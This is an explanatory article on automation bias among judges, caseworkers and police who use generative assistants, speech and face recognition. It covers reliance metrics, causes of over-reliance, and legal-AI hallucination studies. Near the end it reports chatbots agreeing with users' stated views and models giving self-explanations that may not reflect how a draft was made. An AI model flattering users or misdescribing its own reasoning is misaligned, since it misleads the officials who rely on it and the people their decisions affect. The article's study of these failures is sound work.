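# Automation bias in judges and officials who use generative AI and recognition systems in legal work

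## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically, or more than its reliability warrants. Suppose a judge asks a writing tool for a draft ruling, and the tool returns a fluent draft that cites six authorities, one of which does not exist. If the judge signs it without looking up the citations, the court's decision will cite a nonexistent authority that a short search of any case database would have exposed.

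A caseworker who receives a benefits recommendation and a police officer who receives a suggested face match both use decision support, meaning a system that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Legal systems rely on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. How often people do so is harder to measure than it seems, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of the nature of law.

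### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring tools, quotes this standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case roughly "the machine is probably right". It leads to commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

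A judge who signs a draft that cites an invented authority commits an error of commission. If the draft instead leaves out a binding appeal decision and the judge never looks for one, the error is one of omission. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, explains why omissions are hard to catch in drafted text. A reader can check a fabricated citation, but nothing in the text shows that a case is missing, so finding it requires redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save.

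Complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system, is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model for both.

Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Both are behaviours. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is a state of mind, and that people may rely on a system they do not much trust because it saves time. Anchoring is the influence of a first number, draft or suggestion on a later judgment, and it can affect even someone who rejects the suggestion.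 Selective adherence is following machine advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, such as a stereotype about the applicant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied it alongside automation bias in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

### From aviation to law

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with a monitoring aid that signaled when a gauge or map position required a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six that required a response and gave a wrong directive on six others.

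Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so general inattention cannot explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the instruments on their screens were correct.

Researchers then studied automation bias in medicine. In a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Legal scholars at first treated the bias mostly as a procedural concern. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron drew on the psychological research to argue that a hearing officer's check on a computer's decision would have limited value because officers tend to presume that the system is infallible.

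*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that until recently, studies of automation bias came from fields other than government. Ruschemeier (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, observed that the law covered only fully automated decisions and left out those in which a human takes part at some stage. Automation bias occurs in the decisions that the law left out.

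### Four kinds of system

Text generation produces documents, such as a summary of a case file, a draft of a judgment's reasoning or a letter to an applicant. Dialogue systems, or chatbots, answer questions in conversation, as when a clerk asks about a filing deadline and then asks a follow-up. The same language model often does both. A generative assistant is any system that uses a language model to draft, summarise or answer questions in dialogue. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, compared two international surveys of legal technology and found generative tools in legal research, drafting, decision support, public information services and, to a lesser degree, online dispute resolution.

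Speech recognition turns a recording of a hearing or interview into a transcript. Officials then work from the transcript and may never play the recording. According to Williams, the New York courts' interim AI policy treats transcription and translation tools as less sensitive than tools for substantive legal work such as drafting. That ranking makes sense when the tools are considered on their own, but officials can mistake a misheard word in a transcript for a fact in the case.

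Police use image recognition mostly to compare faces. The software converts a face in a photograph to a list of numbers, compares the list with those for stored photographs and returns the closest candidates with similarity scores. An officer then decides whether any candidate is the person in the photograph. The software can return candidates even when that person is not in the database.

### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

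A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the document is finished. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Further training on human feedback makes the replies more coherent and helpful.

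A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, and nothing in this process requires the result to be true. For example, after the words "as the court held in", the likely continuation is a pair of party names, then a year, a volume and a page number. The model's training text contained many citations, so it can supply each piece in the proper form, but together the pieces may name a case that no court ever decided. Generated content that is plausible but false is called a hallucination. Gultekin-Várkonyi attributes hallucination to the aim of predicting tokens, which differs from legal reasoning, and to training text that mixes fact with fiction and bias.

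Many legal products now search real documents before the model writes. This gives the model better material, but the model still describes each retrieved case by predicting words, so it can misstate what the court decided.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that false content comes in the same fluent and often confident language as true content. People checking it therefore can't rely on clumsy prose as a warning sign. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

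### Two rates, and why accuracy hides them

Two fractions capture the basic behaviour:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

In an invented example, a tool recommends an outcome in 100 benefit claims and is right in 90. An official reviews every recommendation. She accepts 88 of the 90 right ones and replaces the other two with wrong decisions of her own. She accepts seven of the ten wrong ones and corrects the other three. Her over-reliance rate is 7 in 10, or 70%, and her under-reliance rate is 2 in 90, or about 2%. Her final decisions are right in 88 + 3 = 91 cases.

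Suppose A would decide 80 of the 100 claims correctly without the tool. An agency that looked only at accuracy would be pleased, since her 91% with the tool is higher than both the tool's 90% and her own 80%. The claimants as a group are better off. But her review was meant to catch the tool's errors, and it missed seven out of ten.

Now compare a second invented official, B, who is more suspicious, and a third who approves everything unread.

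| | Official A | Official B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 90) | 88 | 82 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 91% | 91% | 90% |

A and B have identical accuracy and behave quite differently. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate, and suppose that every rejected wrong output leads to a right decision and every rejected right output to a wrong one. Then

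accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

The over-reliance rate affects accuracy only in proportion to the tool's error rate, 1 − *p*. If the tool is right 90% of the time, A would gain only seven percentage points by eliminating her over-reliance. An official who accepts every output unread will be right 99% of the time if the tool is. As tools improve, accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of whether anyone is checking their output.

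Skitka's experiment found the same pattern in real people. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it, even though they followed 65% of the wrong directives. A questionnaire about trust would not have exposed this over-reliance either, because the aided students underestimated the aid. They thought about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were.

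Accuracy is still a popular measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, and eight reported how often people agreed with the machine. Agreement rates don't separate correct agreement from mistaken agreement. If an official agrees with her tool in 95 out of 100 cases and is wrong to do so in seven of them, her agreement rate is still 95%.

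### Did the machine cause the error?

Even the over-reliance rate doesn't account for the possibility that A may have made some of the seven errors she accepted without the tool. If her usual 80% accuracy held for those ten claims, she would have decided eight correctly alone. With the tool she decided three correctly, so using it led to five fewer correct decisions. If the claims were unusually hard and she would have got only three right alone, the tool made no difference to the number she got right.

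One way to separate the two possibilities is to include a comparison group that works without the tool, as in the flight and prescribing experiments. More commonly, each person answers, sees the machine's advice, and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a version of this design, which yields two finer measures. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the machine's was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when their first answer was wrong and the machine's was right.

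*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this design cannot show whether people relied on the advice if their first answer already matched it, because there is no change to observe. The design also differs from ordinary office work. A judge who opens a finished draft has usually not written down a view beforehand, and having to do so might itself make people more careful. The numbers also may not apply to courts, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

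### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All of these measures need cases with a known right answer, which medicine can often supply. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers knew the correct category for every image, so they could count the errors. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build credibility, then planted 12 wrong ones among the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

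Error can sometimes be measured in legal work. Document review in litigation, where software picks out the relevant files from a fixed collection, has had accepted error measures for over a decade. Williams attributes this to features that generated text lacks: the collection is closed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the governing standard is itself a rate. For most other legal tasks, he argues, the right answer is usually contested and depends on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and what a party is trying to achieve. Two competent judges can choose different sentences on the same facts, so if a judge adopts a machine's proposed sentence and a colleague would have chosen another, the disagreement does not show that the judge over-relied on the machine.

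Responses to generated text are hard to classify as "accepted" or "rejected", because a judge may keep a draft's structure, rewrite two paragraphs and delete a citation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how far the final text departs from the machine's version, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph, and looking at outcomes as well as outputs. Edit distance is easy to compute but ambiguous, since a judge may leave a draft unchanged simply because it is good. Williams similarly notes that a high acceptance rate may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

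Errors are easier to identify in some of the four kinds of system than in others. Researchers can usually tell whether a transcript or a suggested face match is wrong, because a transcript can be checked against the recording and investigators can often establish a person's identity by other means. In a draft ruling, researchers can identify errors in the parts that can be checked against a database, chiefly whether a case exists and whether a quotation is exact. Experiments on drafting will therefore tend to count false citations and misquotations, but a judge who catches all of these may still miss a precedent the draft omits or a one-sided account of the evidence.

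## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their monitoring aid could fail and that their gauges could not, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. So warning people that a tool can fail does not stop them from relying on it. Psychologists have several explanations. People may use the output to save effort, or stop watching a tool that has always worked. They may be short of time, trust the machine's judgment over their own, or feel that it shares the responsibility. These causes overlap, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

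### Saving effort

Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they tend to put as little mental effort into a decision as they can. Accepting a machine's answer takes almost no effort compared with checking it. "People like to take short cuts," as Skitka put it in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

A student who follows a computer's wrong directive may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, under different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer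 and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and students mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. Two similar experiments, about a car and a nuclear plant, also found no general preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to check their gauges, rather than checking and dismissing them. The evidence is indirect, since choosing on paper between two stated percentages is very different from flying. Some students also leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, a difference that is not visible in the average.

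*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person fails to check the machine's answer. In the strong form, the person knows of contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, a judge shows the weak form by never looking up a citation, and the strong form by looking it up, finding nothing and assuming that the database must be incomplete.

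In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, likewise lists the demands of verification among the factors that influence automation bias. The effort of checking varies a lot between legal tasks. Looking up a citation may take a minute, but checking a summary of a 600-page case file means reading the file.

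*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many participants in studies of automation bias had no incentive to review the machine's recommendations properly. It counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies without it used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Five of the nine that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

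Low motivation probably explains some, but not all, of the published effect. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were experts doing a familiar task, yet wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of the most experienced. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and the experimenters reward accuracy.

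### Attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias through attention, and so link it to complacency. Someone with several things to do has to choose, often without noticing, where to look. If a tool has worked well, they check the information behind it less often. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the tool is usually right, and this encourages them to check even less. This is called "learned carelessness". When the tool errs, the person either isn't looking at the evidence that would expose the error or looks at it without taking it in. This can lead to both omission and commission errors.

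Parasuraman and Manzey discuss another finding that fits this account. Complacency falls sharply when a tool's reliability varies over time, and periods of poor performance give people a reason to keep watching it.

But competition between tasks can't fully explain automation bias. Skitka's students also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. Those with the aid did this no better than those without it, although they should have if the aid had freed their attention. They also did not find the work any easier. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review in which Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people with only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

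Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instruction prevents it. Experiments on pilots support this. In a 1992 simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Aviation Today reports a similar result from simulated flights. Although the pilots received a reminder before flying that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false alert. Afterwards, they said that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire.

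Experience can still reduce the bias, as it did among the radiologists, and so can instruction. Skitka ran a second flight experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Those who had automation bias explained to them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. The group that received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the explanation had no effect on omission errors.

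### Why a more reliable tool can be harder to supervise

Learned carelessness implies that people will supervise a better tool less well. If a caseworker handles 20 claims a day with a tool that is right 90% of the time, and checks every claim, she will find about two errors a day. If the tool is right 99% of the time, she will find about one a week, and at 99.9%, one every ten weeks. She does the same amount of checking in each case but finds fewer errors as the tool improves.

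Some relaxation is reasonable. Checking an output is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is again the share of outputs that are right, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. As *p* rises, the left side shrinks, so even a careful official should check less. She shows automation bias only if she checks less than the tool's reliability warrants. The difficulty is that the caseworker bears the cost of checking, while the claimant bears most of the loss from an error. Judged by her own costs, she will stop checking long before claimants would want her to.

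Less checking can also cancel the benefit of a better tool. If a tool is right 90% of the time and its user accepts 10% of its errors, one output in 100 is both wrong and accepted. If a tool is right 99% of the time and nobody checks it, the result is the same, so the office saves time without making claimants any safer. Romeo and Conti describe the same paradox, in which higher accuracy increases trust, which makes people more likely to miss the remaining errors.

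### Workload and time pressure

Time pressure leaves people less attention for checking, but the evidence that it worsens automation bias is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

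The AI's estimates also influenced the experts less dramatically, through anchoring. Researchers often measure anchoring on advice with the formula

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

An official who would have awarded €10,000, sees a suggestion of €20,000 and settles on €14,000 has moved 40% of the way towards the suggestion, which is a weight of advice of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the suggestion, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since moving halfway is often sensible if the advice is good and independent. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, but general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54% of the way. In Rosbach and colleagues' own statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced pathologists'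 final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided answers, relied on the AI less.

Earlier experiments on time pressure produced conflicting results. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that it increased reliance on automation, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that it reduced reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task.

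In extreme cases, people have no time to check the machine's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. This distinction is fair to overworked officials, and although it makes no difference to the people whose claims they wrongly refuse, it does affect the remedy. An office that allows 30 seconds per claim needs more staff or fewer claims, and training officials to be vigilant will not help.

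### Authority and shared responsibility

Many people regard computers as better judges than themselves. In Skitka's first flight experiment, students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.59. The aid did improve accuracy overall, but these students relied on it even when the gauges showed it was wrong.

Belief in the computer's superiority seems to matter more when contrary evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues describe early work by Skitka and her colleagues in which all the relevant information was easily accessible, and this belief strongly predicted whether people followed recommendations that contradicted that information. A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a fairly weak link between the belief and commission errors. They argued that vigilance and effort matter more when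 information is harder to obtain. Both results would make sense if effort determines whether people look at the evidence and their view of the machine determines what they do after seeing it.

Deferring to a machine can be fatal. During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

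Working with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for the result. People tend to put less effort into a task they share with a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that the same happens when one of the group is a computer. In the first flight experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their errors. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids can weaken a user's sense of responsibility, especially when the user sees the aid as a legitimate authority.

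In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs did not differ significantly from students working alone, either in the events they missed or in the wrong directives they followed. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems.

If a weak sense of responsibility is a cause, making people accountable should help. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more. Wilkins notes in a thesis that most accountability research concerns dealings between people and that it is unclear how well the findings apply to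 automation.

### When people distrust the machine instead

People also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which can do as much harm as over-reliance. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even though it outperforms human judgment. If a benefits tool is right more often than the caseworkers, those who routinely override it will wrongly refuse or wrongly pay more claimants than those who accept its advice.

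Over-reliance and aversion may have a common origin. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect see little need to check it and are shocked when it visibly fails. Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first, can greatly reduce trust. Over-reliance is therefore more likely when a tool has a good record or its errors go unnoticed, and aversion just after an obvious error. The same judge could sign unchecked drafts for months and then, after finding one invented case, reject sound research from the same tool.

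People who are unsure of themselves are more likely to accept a machine's advice than people who trust their own judgment over the machine's. Romeo and Conti also cite work by Lu and Yin on how users may over-rely on models that reinforce their existing views and under-rely on models that could correct them, a pattern close to selective adherence. Romeo and Conti say that researchers still don't fully understand why over-reliance and under-reliance are both so common.

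Algorithm aversion offers little protection against omission errors because people usually don't notice them. A tool that often leaves out relevant cases may therefore keep its good reputation.

### Which causes are stronger in court?

The experiments above tested mainly students, online workers, pilots and doctors, so what follows about judges is inference.

Heavy caseloads probably strengthen several of these causes, because they leave less time to check and make a finished draft more attractive. Delegation may add to the problem, because a judge who receives a clerk's draft may not know which parts a generative assistant wrote. The judge and the clerk may also each rely on the other to catch errors. Skitka's study of pairs of students suggests that adding a second reviewer does not necessarily double the scrutiny.

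The duty to give reasons may counter automation bias, since a judge who must explain a decision publicly has a motive to examine the evidence for it. The accountability experiments offer some support for this, but the result with pilots suggests that a formal duty may have little effect on someone who does not already feel responsible. The duty also protects less if the machine writes the reasons.

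The possibility of appeal also creates accountability, but appeals are a poor way for judges to learn which outputs to distrust, because results may take months and many errors never reach a higher court. Meanwhile, every unchallenged decision looks like a success, which is how learned carelessness develops.

Opposing parties are probably the best protection. A lawyer has a strong motive to find mistakes in the other side's case and show the judge the contrary evidence. This resembles Skitka's written scenarios, in which people showed no general preference for the computer when they could see both sources equally well. But the parties normally cannot inspect a judge's draft before the ruling, and a party without a lawyer may not know what to look for. When police apply for a search warrant, the suspect is usually not there to object, and a caseworker deciding a benefit claim often has only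 the claimant's account and the machine's output.

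## What do generated text and chatbots add to the problem?

If software rates a defendant's risk of reoffending at 7 out of 10, the judge must still decide what follows from the score and write the reasons. A generative assistant can supply both the decision and the reasons, in much the same form as the court will publish them. The judge then only has to look for faults in a finished text, but this is often not easy.

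### Good form no longer signals good law

A well-organised judgment in correct legal language used to be some evidence that its author knew the law, because writing one took training and effort. Now that software can generate such text, it no longer is. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, notes that people tend to judge a text true when it is easy to read, so readers may not adjust easily.

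Generated text can have the form of a judgment and still get the law wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment on an unseen case, with access to past rulings that human candidates did not have. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, and a pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 8.

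GPT-4.1 earned 18 of 20 points for the construction of its judgment and none of the 30 for its use of legal provisions. The examiners found that it had made up a legal problem and padded its reasoning with unrelated rulings. Yet Karp and colleagues report that the generated judgments looked correct and polished at first glance, even to the examiners.

The examiners formed this impression even though they knew that AI had written the judgments. But the researchers only noted this in passing and did not measure it. The examiners did then find the errors, but that was their task. A judge with thirty other files to read might not look beyond the first impression. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher, but their remaining errors would still appear in polished prose.

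### A draft anchors more than the outcome

A suggested sentence of four years pulls a judge towards four years. A draft judgment also determines what the case is about, which events come first and which authorities matter. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, calls such choices "micro-judgments" in *Invisible Judgments*, written for the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. She argues that current AI systems make these choices in seconds and show the user only a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than hallucination.

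Suppose a landlord sues for unpaid rent, and the tenant replies that the heating was broken all winter. A generated draft opens with the three missed payments and presents the broken heating as an excuse. The judge could rewrite every sentence but keep that order, without considering whether the landlord broke the contract first. Neither measure described earlier would detect this, because weight of advice can only be calculated from numerical answers, including one given before the advice, and edit distance would show only that the draft was heavily revised.

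Dominguez Braswell argues from experience and has not tested her argument, but she cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions. She concedes that a law clerk's memo has the same effect. One difference is that a judge can ask which other approaches the clerk considered and why the clerk rejected them. A chatbot will also answer that question, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the draft.

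### Checking can cost as much as writing

To check a draft properly, a judge must confirm that each authority exists, supports the point and is still good law. She must also repeat the research to see whether a better authority is missing.

The number of citations to check has grown. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the citations they produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to verify.

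Small rates add up over a document. If each of *n* citations is false with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each citation's accuracy is independent of the others, a document with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would make the share of affected documents lower. Spot checks give limited assurance. Under the same assumption, if a reader checks the first three citations in a GPT-5.1 document and finds them genuine, there is still a 38% chance that at least one of the other seven is false.

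Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a run of accurate text increases the danger because it builds trust just before a fabrication. They illustrate this with a highly simplified mathematical model of how a language model works, in which six correct steps precede a false one. They did not test a real legal tool or any readers, so their account only suggests that learned carelessness can develop within a single document as well as over months of use.

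Cheap drafting also means more documents. In Naito's model, proper review is possible only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of documents, *L* the time needed to review each one and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the total load *V* × *L* grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point of overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted the model to any real institution. However, he cites evidence from patent offices about what happens when time runs short. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

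### Why a real link does not settle the matter

Specialised legal research tools attach sources to their answers but still make errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Of these tools, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries correctly and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

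Those tests took place in 2024 and, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out, predate the publishers' newer assistants, Protégé and CoCounsel. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers doing manual research. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test used 200 questions on US law and did not include the market leaders. The four products were 79% to 81% accurate and the lawyers 71%, according to Xira.

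These tools were wrong about one time in five, less often than the lawyers. Neither test gives an error rate for the current LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products. Williams warns that every such study covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time, so the two sets of figures don't establish a trend.

A link in a chatbot's answer proves that the source exists, but not that it supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a US federal rule for a 30-day limit on appeals. The rule is real and on the right subject, but the claim is too broad, because parties have 60 days when the federal government is involved. Whether a source supports a legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that a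 public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations held 2,203 entries in October 2026, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

Language models are also poor at noticing such errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs, then asked models whether the cited text supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When the case was right and only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the right topic. A hurried judge who follows a link and sees familiar terms may well do the same.

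Demir tested a related weakness using 5,314 passages from US opinions, each with its description of a cited case's ruling removed. Models had to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 items, he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six generative models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items. He used mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may do better. But the result suggests how a tool comes to offer the nearest case when none supports the point.

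### What a summary leaves out

Every summary leaves things out and, as with a draft, nothing on the page shows what is missing. A summary can therefore mislead even when every statement in it is true. For example, a doctor might record in a 300-page disability file that the claimant walked 200 metres during the examination, then add forty pages later that she cannot leave the house on most days. If the summary mentions only the 200 metres, a careful caseworker could follow its link to the file, find the sentence exactly as reported, and refuse the claim without seeing the later entry.

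The caseworker has checked the summary's precision but not its recall. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that the file supports, and recall is the share of the important facts in the file that reach the summary. If a file contains 40 important facts and the summary reports 30 of them accurately and nothing else, the summary has 100% precision and 75% recall. A reader can check precision by looking up each of the summary's statements in the file, but to check recall she has to read the file itself or at least have a list of the important facts it should contain.

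Language models do well when the facts to extract are listed in advance. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract set items, such as the date of the appeal and the fee paid, from 101 procurement cases, and it was about 98% accurate. The examiners therefore considered summarising facts a suitable use. In the disability file, though, nobody thought to list the important fact.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as unavoidable and proposes showing reviewers what a summary omits and which of its claims are unsupported. It is much less clear how often officials miss such omissions in practice. The peer-reviewed studies that Williams surveyed covered hallucinations, research errors, readers' preferences and citation checking, but not reliance on summaries.

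### Conversation and the user's own framing

A chatbot's answer depends on how the question is worded. A clerk who asks "Which cases allow a late appeal because of illness?" assumes that such cases exist, while "Does illness excuse a late appeal?" leaves both answers open. Chatbots also tend to agree with views the user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy.

The clearest measurement of how a user's framing affects a chatbot's accuracy comes from medicine. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases, with software playing the patient. Presenting a case through ordinary conversation instead of a single question changed a model's accuracy by no more than six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient presented the case in a biased way. The study involved no real patients, and the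 effect may differ in size for legal questions.

Chatbots give selective adherence a new form. An official who dislikes a risk score has to ignore or override it. With a chatbot, she can, without noticing, phrase her question in a way that produces the advice she prefers, and then treat the answer as a second opinion. She can also ask the same question again. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question in up to half of the queries, even with the randomness setting at zero. Someone who asks only once sees no sign that the answer might have been different.

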